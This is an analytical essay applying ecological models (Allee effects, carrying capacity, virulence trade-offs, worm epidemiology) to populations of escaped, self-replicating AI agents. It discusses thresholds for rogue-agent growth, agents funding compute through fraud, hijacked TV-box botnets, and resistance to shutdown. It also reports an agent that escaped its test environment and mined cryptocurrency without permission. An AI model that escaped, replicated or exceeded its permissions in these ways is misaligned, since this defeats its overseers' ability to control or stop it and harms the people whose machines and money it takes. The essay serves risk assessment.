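In the formula above, an agent's prospects are the same whether it is alone or among thousands, but many animals do better in groups. In 1932 the ecologists W. C. Allee and Edith Bowen reported that goldfish in water containing poisonous colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. Biologists now call it an Allee effect when growth per individual rises with population size.

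In the strong form of the Allee effect, a population below a threshold size shrinks on average, and it needs good luck or new arrivals to get past the threshold. This is worse than facing only the bad luck described above, where a small population with a birth rate above its death rate grows on average and sometimes survives.

A common cause of Allee effects in animals is that individuals in a sparse population have trouble finding a mate. Agents don't need mates, so an Allee effect among them would need a different cause. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, propose collaboration.

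### How collaboration could create a threshold

Crawley and Tanaka write N for the number of agents in the population and τ for the average duration of an attempt to add more. During that time the population loses a fraction μ of its agents. A successful attempt adds κ new agents for each agent that took part.

If every agent works alone and succeeds with probability q, the population changes according to

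τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The agent population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller. Whether it grows or shrinks doesn't depend on the number of agents, N, because doubling N doubles both the gains and the losses.

Now suppose that all the agents work together on one attempt. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 pooled their discoveries on a message board, so this is not far-fetched. The probability of success then depends on the size of the group, and Crawley and Tanaka write it as p(N):

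τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

To work out p(N), they treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Searching one level deeper solves a constant fraction of the cases that have failed so far, but it also multiplies the number of paths to explore. If N agents divide the search without duplicating each other's work, they can explore N times as many paths. The result is

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

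Here p_ref is the success rate of a tested group, and N_ref is the size of that group. The exponent β, which Crawley and Tanaka call the collaboration gain, determines how much a larger group helps. Each doubling of the group's size multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β).

The population reaches its threshold when gains equal losses, which happens when p(N) = μ/κ. Solving for N gives the critical population:

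N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10 per cent of the time. They would need to succeed 20 per cent of the time to replace their losses, so a group of this size would shrink and the agents appear safe. With β = 0.035, each doubling of the group lowers the chance of failure by only 2.4 per cent, but the success rate still reaches 20 per cent at about 463 agents. A population of 500 would therefore grow, even though each agent is no more capable than before.

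Growth just above the threshold would be slow. For example, if each success adds one new agent per existing agent and the population loses a fifth of its agents during each attempt, it would grow by about 2 per cent per attempt.

Crawley and Tanaka conclude that developers should test larger and larger groups in controlled environments and measure how the success rate changes. They found no published results for groups of more than 16 agents on cybersecurity tasks, while OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem. If a group that large escaped together, it could start above a threshold that a few escaped agents would never reach, though its members would probably share a model and an account.

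### How far to trust the threshold

Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy, and nobody has measured such a threshold in real agents. The figure of 463 depends heavily on the numbers they chose for the example. If defenders doubled the losses, so that the agents needed a success rate of 40 per cent, the critical population would rise to about 1.7 million. If losses halved, it would fall to 16.

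The only evidence for β on a cybersecurity task comes from OpenAI's results for its model GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can write a working exploit for a known flaw. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents at each of five levels of reasoning effort, and β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069. With the rest of the example unchanged, the critical population would be about 1,780 for the lowest β and 88 for the highest. Each fit uses only three points, and writing an exploit is one part of setting up another agent.

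The benefit of working together may also taper off. Crawley and Tanaka cite an experiment in which success at reproducing software kept rising as the number of agents grew to 1,024. But they also cite evidence that the work of coordinating can cancel the gains. They recalculated the example under several assumptions.

| How useful work changes with the number of agents | Populations that grow |
| --- | --- |
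| Rises in proportion | Above about 463 |
| Rises more slowly (as N^0.72) | Above about 1,714 |
| Levels off, on a scale of 1,500 agents | Above about 550 |
| Peaks at 1,500 agents, then falls | Between about 761 and 2,610 |

In the last two cases, the lowest β from SEC-Bench Pro would be too small for a population of any size to grow.

The share of agents that defenders remove is also unlikely to stay constant as the population grows. It may rise because a larger population attracts more attention, or fall because defenders can't keep up. *Allee Effects Driven by Predation* (Gascoigne and Lipcius, 2004) describes how each prey animal is safer in a larger group if predators can eat only a limited number. Similarly, if a security team could remove 20 agents a day and each agent added another every ten days, a population below 200 would shrink and one above 200 would grow, even if the agents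 never cooperated.

The most important assumption may be that one success adds agents in proportion to the population. This could be true if the agents found a flaw that each of them could use on a different machine, but not if they broke into a single company with room for ten more agents. Each attempt would then add at most ten agents while the population lost a fifth of its members, so any population above fifty would shrink. The model also ignores shortages of computers, so it cannot show where growth would stop.

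When attempts succeed or fail for all agents at once, the usual outcome can be worse than the average outcome, which is what the equation follows. Suppose again that a success adds one agent per existing agent and that a fifth of agents are lost each time. The population is multiplied by 1.8 after a success and by 0.8 after a failure. At a success rate of 20 per cent, the average multiplier is 1, but one success and four failures leave only 1.8 × 0.8⁴, or 74 per cent, of the original population. Long-run growth, judged by the geometric mean as Blackburn and colleagues require, would need a success rate of about 27.5 per cent, which would raise the critical population in the example from 463 to about 7,800.

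These problems make the number useless as a forecast, but most of them don't undermine the warning about small tests. If collaboration helps agents spread, a test with 16 agents cannot show that 1,000 would die out.

### The forecast of 100,000 rogue agents

Escaped agents do not die out in the forecaster Alvin Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline* (May 2025), an alternative version of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI. In Ånestrand's version, a developer releases the weights of a capable model in mid-2026. Some people run the model carelessly, and others deliberately send agents out to replicate, often with some cryptocurrency to start with. About 100,000 rogue agents are running by November 2026 and about a million by the following spring. Most of them exist to earn money, and governments cannot remove them all without shutting down most data centres.

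In the scenario, the population grows from a thousand agents at the start of July to 100,000 in mid-November. It doubles about every three weeks, far more slowly than in Anthropic's estimate or Palisade's simulation. By May 2026, Palisade had also shown that open-weight models could copy themselves to undefended machines, so that part of the scenario happened roughly on schedule.

The forecast of 100,000 agents by mid-November 2026 looks far too high on the evidence so far. In October, Crawley and Tanaka still presented their theory as a prediction about something nobody had yet observed. The forecast could still come true if a thousand agents were already running unnoticed by then, but they would have to double about every six days until mid-November.

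A small population could escape notice. The anthropologist John Hawks mentions in *Why do some invasive species start to succeed only after a delay?* that the Mediterranean fruit fly may have lived in California for more than fifty years before anyone discovered it in 1975. The 100,000 agents in the scenario would be harder to overlook, because they rent servers, run scams and attack power grids.

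A population of agents is established if it lasts after people stop launching new ones. Even a count of 100,000 would not prove this, because many of Ånestrand's agents start with money from the people who deploy them, and continued launches can keep a population large.

We also can't infer how many escapes have failed from the lack of a known population. Very few agents may have escaped, or many may have escaped and soon stopped running. Biologists miss failed introductions because nobody records the birds that disappeared, and a failed agent may leave no trace except an unpaid server bill.

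## Can agents that live on human-built hardware displace humans?

AI agents depend on people for chips, electricity, networks and repairs, while most invasive species feed themselves. Water hyacinth in a Louisiana bayou lives on sunlight and the nutrients in the water, so it would keep growing if everybody left the state. An AI agent on a server in New Orleans would stop when the power failed and the backup generator ran out of diesel.

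The agents' dependence on human-built hardware could protect people in two ways. A shortage of hardware might keep the number of agents small, and agents that did too much damage might lose the supplies they need to run. How much this protects people depends on which hardware the agents can reach, and on whether people can cut off the agents' access without losing their own.

### What stops a population from growing

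In 1838 the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed an equation for growth that slows as a population fills its surroundings. Biologists call it the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the size of the population, r is its growth rate when resources are plentiful, and K is the carrying capacity, the population that the available resources can sustain. While N is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. When N is half of K, growth per individual is half its maximum, and when N reaches K, growth stops.

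Klein reports that the reindeer herd on St Matthew Island reached about 6,000 in 1963 and had collapsed to 42 by 1966, after eating most of the slow-growing lichen it needed in winter. Agents do not use up hardware the way the reindeer used up lichen, because a processor that runs one agent today can run another tomorrow. A population of agents that outgrew its hardware would therefore be more likely to level off than to collapse, unless the crowding led the hardware's owners to notice and remove the agents.

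For AI agents, the carrying capacity is roughly the supply of compute divided by what each agent uses. *Towards Eusociality Using an Inverse Agent Based Model* (2022) applies the same idea to simulated foraging agents, counting how many could survive on the resources that arrive at each step. Some of the simulated populations stayed well above that number because births used no resources and new agents kept replacing those that died. Likewise, a count of AI agents could look high if new ones kept starting on free trials that soon ran out.

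The limit also depends on how fast agents lose the machines they have. The ecologist Richard Levins showed this for insect pests in *Some Demographic and Genetic Consequences of Environmental Heterogeneity for Biological Control* (1969). He treated a region as a set of patches that pests colonise and later disappear from. With machines in place of patches, and one agent per machine, his model becomes

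dN/dt = cN(h − N/M) − eN

M is the number of machines that agents try to enter, and h is the fraction that are vulnerable. Each agent would add others at rate c if every machine were vulnerable and free, and agents stop running at rate e. Growth ends when

N = M(h − e/c)

Suppose there are a million machines, and agents would spread five times as fast as they stop, so e/c is 0.2. If every machine is vulnerable, the population levels off at 800,000. If owners secure half the machines, it levels off at 300,000. If they secure 80 per cent, the agents die out, even though 200,000 machines are still vulnerable.

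This result also applies to agents, because they have to replace their losses by finding new machines, and every attempt on a secured machine is wasted. The effect is weaker if agents can easily tell which machines are vulnerable and skip the rest. Crawley and Tanaka note that once compute or passwords became scarce, the number of agents each success adds would depend on population size.

Agents that compete for the same machines may also interfere with each other. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), agents repeatedly decided whether to try for a shared resource without knowing its capacity or the number of competitors, and every attempt carried a penalty. More sophisticated agents did better or worse as a group depending on the ratio of capacity to population. More capable agents therefore won't necessarily fill the available hardware more efficiently.

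### Who controls the supply

An agent that copies its own weights can only use machines that can hold them. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, which rules out nearly every home computer, while a model small enough for a household device could use far more machines.

An agent that deploys other open-weight models can choose one that fits each machine it finds. This raises the number of agents the hardware can sustain, although many of them may be too weak to deploy more agents themselves.

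For agents that use a hosted model, the limit on their numbers is how many accounts they can keep open, and it falls to zero if the provider closes them all. Starlings don't depend on a provider that could cut them off. However, a commenter on *Personality self-replicators* says such an agent could switch models almost as easily as it changes its prompt, so agents refused by one provider might just move to another. The commenter also expects these agents to use frontier models, which few companies offer, so a handful of providers acting together could still cut off most of the supply.

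Agents that pay for compute also have to earn more than they cost to run. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument Jack Clark summarises in his newsletter, expects compute to become more expensive as models improve, because a smarter model earns more from the same processor. Escaped agents would then bid against companies that run equally good models legally. An agent that earned less per hour than those companies could be priced out even if nobody noticed it had escaped.

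### METR's estimate of what agents could earn

METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, studied this kind of self-funding population in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). In its scenario, agents that have escaped or been released earn money, buy compute and run more agents. METR estimated that they would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 per cent of the proceeds of business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to get a payment.

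The agents would not have to buy computing power from large cloud companies that check their customers' identities. METR pointed out that a significant share of the world's inference capacity is in gaming graphics cards, which shops sell in small batches. It thought the authorities would struggle to shut down many small, hidden clusters of these cards. METR found no decisive barrier to a population of agents that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

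If the agents earned $100 million a year and spent it all renting Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre processor, at $3 an hour, they could keep about 3,800 running all year. If the price doubled, as Patel's argument suggests it might, they could afford half as many. The 5 per cent share is the most important assumption, because human fraudsters can use the same models and would compete for the same victims.

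METR nevertheless gave the scenario lower priority because several things would all have to go wrong. For example, developers would have to release dangerous agents or fail to secure them, and the agents would need some way to do large-scale damage. METR still considered some of the abilities involved, such as adapting to obstacles, important for other risks. METR's later *Progress Report* (2025) sets out a broader plan to assess the near-term risk of losing control of frontier AI across the industry.

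Some of METR's conditions look easier to meet since Palisade's copying experiments and the break-in at Hugging Face. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also mentions an experimental agent, built by researchers linked to Alibaba, that got out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. That agent turned compute into money, which is half of METR's cycle. Nobody has reported an agent that completed the cycle by paying for its own compute with money from crime.

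### What fifteen TV boxes can run

The fifteen linked TV boxes in Anthropic's experiments of October 2026 were a weaker but much more common source of compute. They were off-brand Android boxes that cost about $55 each, and together they ran Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, a model with 26 billion parameters, at 0.39 tokens per second. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that each box had only 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory, so the model had to be spread across all fifteen.

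A criminal could plausibly control enough devices to run many such models. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that the Kimwolf botnet contains more than 1.8 million hijacked Android devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives Anthropic's estimate that a fleet of about this size could run 133,000 copies of the model, with the combined output of roughly 40 H100s. Smaller fleets would run proportionally fewer copies and produce proportionally less output.

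| Boxes | Copies of the model | Tokens per second | Equivalent in H100s | Retail price of the boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.0003 | $825 |
| 1.5 million | 100,000 | 39,000 | 30 | $82.5 million |
| 2 million | 133,000 | 52,000 | 40 | $110 million |

A population of 100,000 agents on TV boxes would therefore have about as much computing power as four data-centre servers with eight H100s each. At roughly $30,000 per H100, the processors would cost less than a million dollars. This comparison overstates the boxes' performance, because Anthropic measured their speed on a local network, and fifteen boxes in fifteen different homes would lose more time sending data to each other.

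Each agent would also be extremely slow. At 0.39 tokens per second, it would take a day to produce about 34,000 tokens, which an agent running at 50 tokens per second produces in 11 minutes. Counting individuals can be similarly misleading with animals, since a field that feeds one cow can feed hundreds of voles. Ecologists can instead compare such populations by how much food or energy they use, and total tokens per second is a similar measure for agents. The 3,800 rented H100s in the example above would produce more tokens per second than a hundred fleets of 1.5 million boxes.

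Breaking into one data-centre server that has eight H100s would add as much capacity as hijacking 400,000 boxes. Anthropic warned that replicators might target data-centre processors, but its experiments did not show replication through commercial data centres, as The Korea Times notes.

In a separate copying test, the researchers set up eight Google Cloud machines that imitated Android devices, each with a debugging port that required no password. GLM-5.2 moved from one to the next, transferred the files and started a model on each. It reached all eight in four of the five trials and seven in the other.

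But GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a far smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the imitation devices instead of copying itself. If Llama cannot continue the process, the eight new installations do not count as members of an agent population. Tom's Hardware concludes that no model is both small enough to fit on cheap devices and reliable enough at replicating. The open port was a more realistic part of the test, since Centrum.cz reports that some boxes in the Kimwolf botnet left the factory with the same weakness.

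### What the critics of the experiments said

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw no security crisis in a small model running on cheap TV boxes. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), he called the post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". The figures above support him for today's devices, because the whole fleet would have less computing power than a small company could rent.

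Michael Bailey objected, in comments to Engadget, that a real AI botnet would probably put only a small coordination tool on each device, which would take instructions from elsewhere in the network. Most hijacked devices would then not run a model. Such a network could spread faster because it would have less to install, but it would depend on the minority of machines that did run models. Bailey expects AI to make botnets cheaper to build but not to give them new abilities, and he thinks patches and good passwords will still work against them.

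Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it reasonable to study the scenario after the summer's incidents. She said it was possible but not guaranteed, and that nobody yet knows how likely it is. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried. In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, he pointed out that there may be no single place to shut down agents spread over many devices.

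Li and Martin can both be right, because a population can be hard to remove and still be too weak to do much. TV boxes put a low limit on what agents could do, but that limit rises if smaller models improve, and it matters much less if the agents can rent or steal better hardware.

### Does dependence make agents harmless?

Some animals depend on people almost as completely as AI agents do. When the last 36 residents of St Kilda, an island group west of Scotland, left in August 1930, the house mice that lived in their homes soon died out, while the islands' field mice survived. *The Mice of St Kilda* (Harrisson and Moy-Thomas, 1933) described the house mouse's poor prospects. House mice have never displaced people from a town, because they live on what people grow and build. But they still spoil food and spread disease, so their dependence on people doesn't prevent them from doing harm.

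In *Darwin among the Machines* (1863), Samuel Butler suggested that machines would probably treat people kindly because they would depend on people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests this idea with a mathematical model of two populations. In the model, aligned AI systems devote some of their resources to helping people, while self-directed systems devote everything to replication.

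An aligned lineage (a group of AI systems that share the same technology) gains no competitive advantage from being useful to people in general. If its help makes people richer and they build more data centres, self-directed lineages can use those too. Natural selection favours help only if the helpers get something back that the others don't. In Lo and Zhao's model, this can happen after a failure that affects a whole lineage at once, if people restart the systems that helped them and leave the others off.

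A simplified example shows how this works. In normal periods, self-directed agents double in number while aligned ones grow by half. In one period in ten, a shared failure stops every agent, and people restart only the aligned ones. If a fraction f of a lineage is aligned, its long-run growth rate per period is

0.9 ln(2 − 0.5f) + 0.1 ln(f)

The most successful lineage devotes 40 per cent of its agents to helping people (f = 0.4). If people restarted all agents alike, the best share would be zero. It would also be zero if the self-directed agents could restart about 31 per cent or more of their own number without help.

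Most of the human help that escaped agents rely on keeps all machines running, infected or not. After a power cut, an electricity company reconnects the whole street without checking for infected TV boxes. People who replace a broken box may give an agent another host. By Lo and Zhao's reasoning, this kind of dependence gives agents no incentive to behave well.

Lo and Zhao find that if AI systems cannot recover from failures by themselves, a shrinking human population also weakens the AI population. Under their assumptions, this stops AI from driving human numbers to zero, though the human population could still fall a long way before the decline stopped. The result also depends on their assumption about how AI affects human population growth, an effect nobody has measured.

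People are better protected when they can disconnect infected devices selectively. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* cites the response to Mirai, a botnet of household devices. When internet providers restricted infected customers' connections and told them why, 92 per cent of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent when providers did not notify customers. This kind of restriction disrupts the agents much more than the household. Turning off the electricity would also stop agents, but it would shut down hospitals and water pumps too.

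### Why parasites rarely wipe out their hosts

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in his criticism of *Evolvable AI*, remarked that parasites rarely destroy their host populations. Smith, Sax and Lafferty found in *Evidence for the Role of Infectious Disease in Species Extinction and Endangerment* (2006) that infectious disease had contributed to fewer than 4 per cent of the 833 known plant and animal extinctions since 1500. Whether people would be similarly safe from AI depends on why parasites rarely destroy their host populations.

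Part of the explanation is the trade-off theory of virulence, which Roy Anderson and Robert May developed in *Coevolution of Hosts and Parasites* (1982). They measured a parasite's success by the number of new hosts that each infected host infects:

R₀ = βS/(μ + α + γ)

S is the number of hosts that can catch the parasite, and β is the rate at which it passes from one to another. The denominator adds up the rates at which hosts die of something else (μ), die of the parasite (α, the virulence) or recover (γ). A parasite that makes more copies of itself in a host usually spreads more easily and does more damage, so β rises with α. If virulence had no such benefit, the most successful parasite would do no harm at all.

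Suppose that β increases with the square root of α. Then R₀ is highest when α = μ + γ, and the most successful parasite kills half the hosts it infects. Other relationships between spread and damage give other answers, but the theory does not imply that parasites must evolve to be harmless.

Australian scientists saw something like this after they released myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99 per cent of infected rabbits. Fenner and Marshall's 1957 comparison of field strains showed that somewhat milder ones had become common within a few years, though many still killed 70 to 95 per cent. Rabbits infected with the milder strains lived longer, so mosquitoes had more time to pick up the virus from them.

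As S falls, each infected host infects fewer others, and the disease can disappear before the last host dies. Surviving hosts lose this protection if the parasite can live on something else. De Castro and Bolker's *Mechanisms of Disease-Induced Extinction* (2005) identified other host species that keep a disease going as one of the main ways disease can cause extinction. The chytrid fungus that kills amphibians infects many species and can survive for a time in water, so it can persist while a vulnerable frog species disappears. Scheele and colleagues (2019) linked it to the presumed extinction of 90 species, although other researchers questioned the evidence for that count.

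The trade-off applies fairly well to an agent and the machine it runs on. An agent that makes a TV box freeze may lose the box when the owner unplugs it, while an agent that uses the box only at night may keep it long enough to spread to several others. Selection could therefore favour agents that disrupt their machines less, if agents differ in this respect and pass the difference on.

An agent's host is the machine it runs on, not the people it may harm. An agent that empties a stranger's bank account does not damage the TV box it runs on, so the trade-off between harming a host and spreading from it does not select against the theft. Harm to people may eventually shrink the supply of machines, but that would affect all agents, not particularly the ones that caused the harm. Even where the trade-off does apply, restraint takes time to evolve, as with myxoma virus, whose milder strains came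 too late to help the first rabbits infected.

Boudry's remark is therefore a reasonable argument against predictions of total destruction, but a poor reason to expect escaped agents to do little harm to people.

### Do agents and people need the same things?

Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry and argue that replicating AI systems would divert resources that people need. Agents could do this without attacking anyone, by using up something people cannot do without.

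Competition from introduced species can make native species scarcer, but it has rarely wiped them out. Mark Davis concluded in *Biotic Globalization* (2003) that competition was less likely to cause extinctions than predation or habitat loss. Sax and Gaines reported in *Species Invasions and Extinction* (2008) that about 2,000 introduced plant species live in the wild in New Zealand alongside a similar number of native ones, and that only three native species had died out. More may die out, since competition can take centuries to eliminate a plant species, but so far most have survived because competitors rarely need exactly the same resources in the same places.

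The needs of people and agents overlap even less, since people need food, water and somewhere to live, while agents need processors and electricity. The 1.5 million TV boxes would use about 7.5 megawatts if each drew 5 watts, whereas a large AI data centre can use several hundred. Many of the boxes would be switched on anyway. Agents that fund themselves through fraud take money directly from people, which seriously harms the victims, but $100 million a year is too little to displace a population.

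The small overlap is not permanent, because electricity can substitute for almost anything else people want. Enough demand for it could raise the price of heating, pumping water and making fertiliser, and data centres also take land and cooling water. Müller and colleagues' claim could then come true without the agents needing food. Nearly all the electricity AI now uses goes to systems that companies run on purpose, and a population of escaped agents would have to grow enormously before it made much difference to the total.

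### What would end the dependence

Computers need frequent attention. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. The researchers attributed about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Software handled most of the restarts, and only three required significant manual work, but software cannot replace a burnt-out processor or repair a cooling pump.

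Replacing the processors is harder still. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine relies on parts from hundreds of suppliers. To do without people altogether, agents would also need robots that could mine, refine, manufacture and repair equipment, including the robots themselves. Being able to copy their files to a new server every hour does not bring agents any closer to having these machines or robots.

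In Lo and Zhao's model, though, people can lose their influence before the agents become fully independent. Once AI systems can restore enough of their population after a failure, their incentive to help people disappears. It can also disappear without any new technology, if the AI population can keep growing unaided and outgrows the help that people can give.

People could lose the ability to cut agents off well before robots can run a chip factory. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, says in Futurism that soon nobody may be able to shut down a rogue AI that has copied itself to thousands of computers. Those computers would still need human-made parts and human-run power stations, but shutting off the supply would require their owners to act together and accept the harm to themselves. Agents with money could also pay for help, for example by hiring an electrician online to repair a small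 server room, and the electrician may never find out that the customer is not a person.

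## What do computer worms show about these differences?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself across a network to other machines without anyone's help. Worms have four of the five features that set self-replicating AI agents apart from invasive species: they copy themselves without generations, run on hardware that people build and power, can hide, and have human authors. But they don't plan. Until recently, every worm tried only the methods of breaking in that its author had programmed, and it failed on any machine where none of them worked.

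Worms therefore show what the other four differences do on their own. If a finding about starlings fails for worms, it can fail for agents even if they don't plan. Comparisons of speed need care because worms are much smaller than agents. The fastest worm, Slammer, was 376 bytes long, and a 100-gigabyte weights file is about 270 million times larger.

### Five worms since 1988

| Worm | Early doubling time | Machines infected | What ended its growth | Remnants |
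| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morris (1988) | Not measured | Perhaps 6,000 | Administrators disconnected and repaired machines | Gone within days |
| Code Red (2001) | 37 minutes | 359,000 | A stop date in its own code | Came back every month for at least several months |
| Slammer (2003) | 8.5 seconds | At least 75,000 | Few vulnerable machines were left | Security firms still detected it in 2016 |
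| Conficker (2008) | Not measured | Perhaps 9 million | Few vulnerable machines were left | Nearly a million machines after six years |
| Mirai (2016) | 75 minutes | 600,000 | Repairs, and competition between variants | People still build botnets from its code |

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the first malicious worm at 6 p.m. on 2 November 1988. The first public warning followed six and a half hours later, according to Moore, Shannon and claffy in *Code-Red* (2002). Eugene Spafford's analysis, *The Internet Worm Program* (1988), describes how the worm disguised itself as an ordinary program. The disguise did little to hide it, because the worm infected the same machines repeatedly until they slowed to a halt.

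Nobody counted the machines infected by the Morris worm of 1988. *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*, a 2001 post to a mailing list for network operators, repeats the usual estimate of 10 per cent of the internet. The programmer Paul Graham, who says he was there when the estimate was made, wrote in *The Submarine* (2005) that someone had guessed both the size of the internet and the share infected.

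Code Red failed at first because its author had made a mistake in generating random numbers. Every copy tried the same list of addresses, so most attempts went to machines that were already infected or immune. A version without the mistake appeared on 19 July 2001 and infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. It stopped spreading at midnight, as its author had programmed it to, but some machines with the wrong date kept it going until 1 August, when its code allowed it to spread again.

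The Slammer worm shows how fast software can spread without any intelligence. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. Water hyacinth takes about 140,000 times as long to double. *Inside the Slammer Worm*, a longer article by the same team, reports that the worm reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It would have spread even faster if the copies' traffic had not used up the bandwidth they needed. Many sites began to block the traffic within an hour, but by then nearly all vulnerable machines were already infected.

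Conficker spread more slowly but lasted much longer. It hid by switching off Windows updates and antivirus programs, and it blocked access to security firms' websites. Infected machines checked a changing list of web addresses for instructions. In early 2009, a group of companies and researchers took control of those addresses, which mostly stopped the worm's creators from sending it instructions.

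The worm continued to spread without them. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used nearly six years of records from the captured addresses to follow Conficker in 62 countries. Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, when the worm had run out of unprotected machines. They then fell by 37 per cent a year in the median country, halving about every 18 months. Nearly a million machines were still infected in 2014. At the same rate, that number would take about ten more years to fall to 10,000.

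A population that shrinks every year has not established itself by Blackburn and colleagues' standard. The Conficker worm shows that such a population can persist for decades, at least if few people try hard to remove it.

National clean-up centres, which told internet providers about infected customers, made no visible difference to Conficker. Only a handful of countries had one, so comparing countries could have missed a modest effect. Asghari and colleagues suspect that some providers ignored Conficker because its creators could no longer use it. Ignoring it may have been a mistake, since between 6 and 15 per cent of the machines in a newer and more dangerous botnet seemed to have Conficker too. Providers who restricted the connections of customers with Mirai did much better, as the response in NDTV's article shows.

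Mirai infected cameras, routers and other household devices. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) counted about 65,000 infections in the first 20 hours. Mirai's creators published its code in autumn 2016, and the number of infected devices peaked at about 600,000 in late November, after someone had added a new way to infect devices. Mirai was less independent than the other four worms because infected devices searched for new victims but relied on the operators' servers to infect them.

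Worms' dependence on human-built hardware sometimes curbed them and sometimes helped them persist. Code Red existed only in memory, so restarting a machine removed it, though the machine could be reinfected within minutes. The number of infected machines rose each morning and fell each evening as office workers switched their computers on and off. Conficker lasted because people kept vulnerable machines running for years, and it declined even more slowly than Windows XP was replaced.

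### The equation for worm growth

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, found that a single equation described Code Red's growth quite well:

da/dt = ka(1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines that are infected, and t is time in hours. The constant k is the number of machines that each infected machine infects per hour at the start, when nearly all vulnerable machines are still uninfected. As the worm spreads, more of its attempts go to machines it has already infected, and the factor (1 − a) accounts for this.

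This is Verhulst's logistic equation again, with the population expressed as a share of its carrying capacity. The equation assumes that every infected machine is equally likely to reach every vulnerable one, and that nobody patches or cleans a machine while the worm is spreading. The second assumption is reasonable for an outbreak that lasts hours, but not for one that lasts as long as Conficker did.

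For the July outbreak, Staniford and colleagues estimated k at 1.8. If a worm starts on one of N vulnerable machines, the equation implies that it needs about ln(N)/k hours to infect half of them, which is 7.1 hours for 359,000 machines. The outbreak began at about 10:00 Universal Time, and the fitted curve reaches the halfway point just before 17:00. The numbers are consistent, but this isn't an independent test because k comes from the same curve. A k of 1.8 also implies a doubling time of 23 minutes rather than the 37 that Moore and colleagues later gave, so neither figure is exact.

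The number of vulnerable machines has little effect on how long the worm takes to infect half of them. With ten times as many machines and the same k, it would need only another 1.3 hours. The number of founders also matters less than it does for animals. Starting with a thousand founders instead of one would save the worm 3.8 hours, but the outbreak would end up the same size. A single founder can't die out by bad luck in this model because an infected machine never recovers.

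Patches slow a worm because its random attempts find vulnerable machines less often, which lowers its growth rate, k. When Code Red returned in August, k had fallen to about 0.7, and Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half the vulnerable machines in the eleven days between outbreaks.

Owners probably deserve less credit than that for the slower growth of the second outbreak. Moore, Shannon and claffy checked a random sample of the infected machines every day and found that only 32 per cent had been patched before the worm came back, despite heavy news coverage. The share rose to 64 per cent only after people saw the worm spreading again. The second outbreak also reached about 275,000 machines, 77 per cent as many as the first, so patching alone doesn't explain why it grew so much more slowly.

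### Why worms have no advancing front

Animals mostly spread to places next to the ones they already occupy. In 1937 the statistician Ronald Fisher, who was studying how a useful gene spreads, added a term for movement to the logistic equation:

∂a/∂t = ra(1 − a) + D ∂²a/∂x²

For an invading animal, a is now the population density at position x, as a share of the maximum density there. The growth rate is still r. The diffusion coefficient D measures how far individuals wander. On open ground, their average squared distance from the starting point increases by 4D every year. The last term describes the movement of animals from crowded places to emptier ones.

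The solution is a front that advances at a constant speed:

v = 2√(rD)

This follows from a rough derivation. Far from the release site, the population is too sparse for crowding to matter. After time t, its density at distance x is roughly proportional to e^(rt) × e^(−x²/4Dt). The first factor comes from growth, and the second is small because few animals wander that far. The front is where the two factors cancel, so rt = x²/4Dt. Solving for x gives x = 2√(rD) × t.

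For example, if r is 1 per year and D is 25 square kilometres per year, the front moves 10 kilometres a year. Doubling the growth rate would raise its speed by only 41 per cent. J. G. Skellam showed in *Random Dispersal in Theoretical Populations* (1951) that muskrats spread through central Europe in roughly this way after a landowner released a few near Prague in 1905. The square root of the area they occupied increased steadily.

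Animals behind the front have nowhere new to go, so only those near it add territory. Code Red had no front because its copies chose addresses at random, so a machine in Prague was as likely to infect one in Perth as one next door. The infected share of vulnerable machines was then about the same everywhere, which makes the movement term zero and leaves the worm equation, with k in place of r. Moore, Shannon and claffy called geographical boundaries "meaningless" in such an outbreak. The United States had 44 per cent of the infected machines and South Korea 11 per cent.

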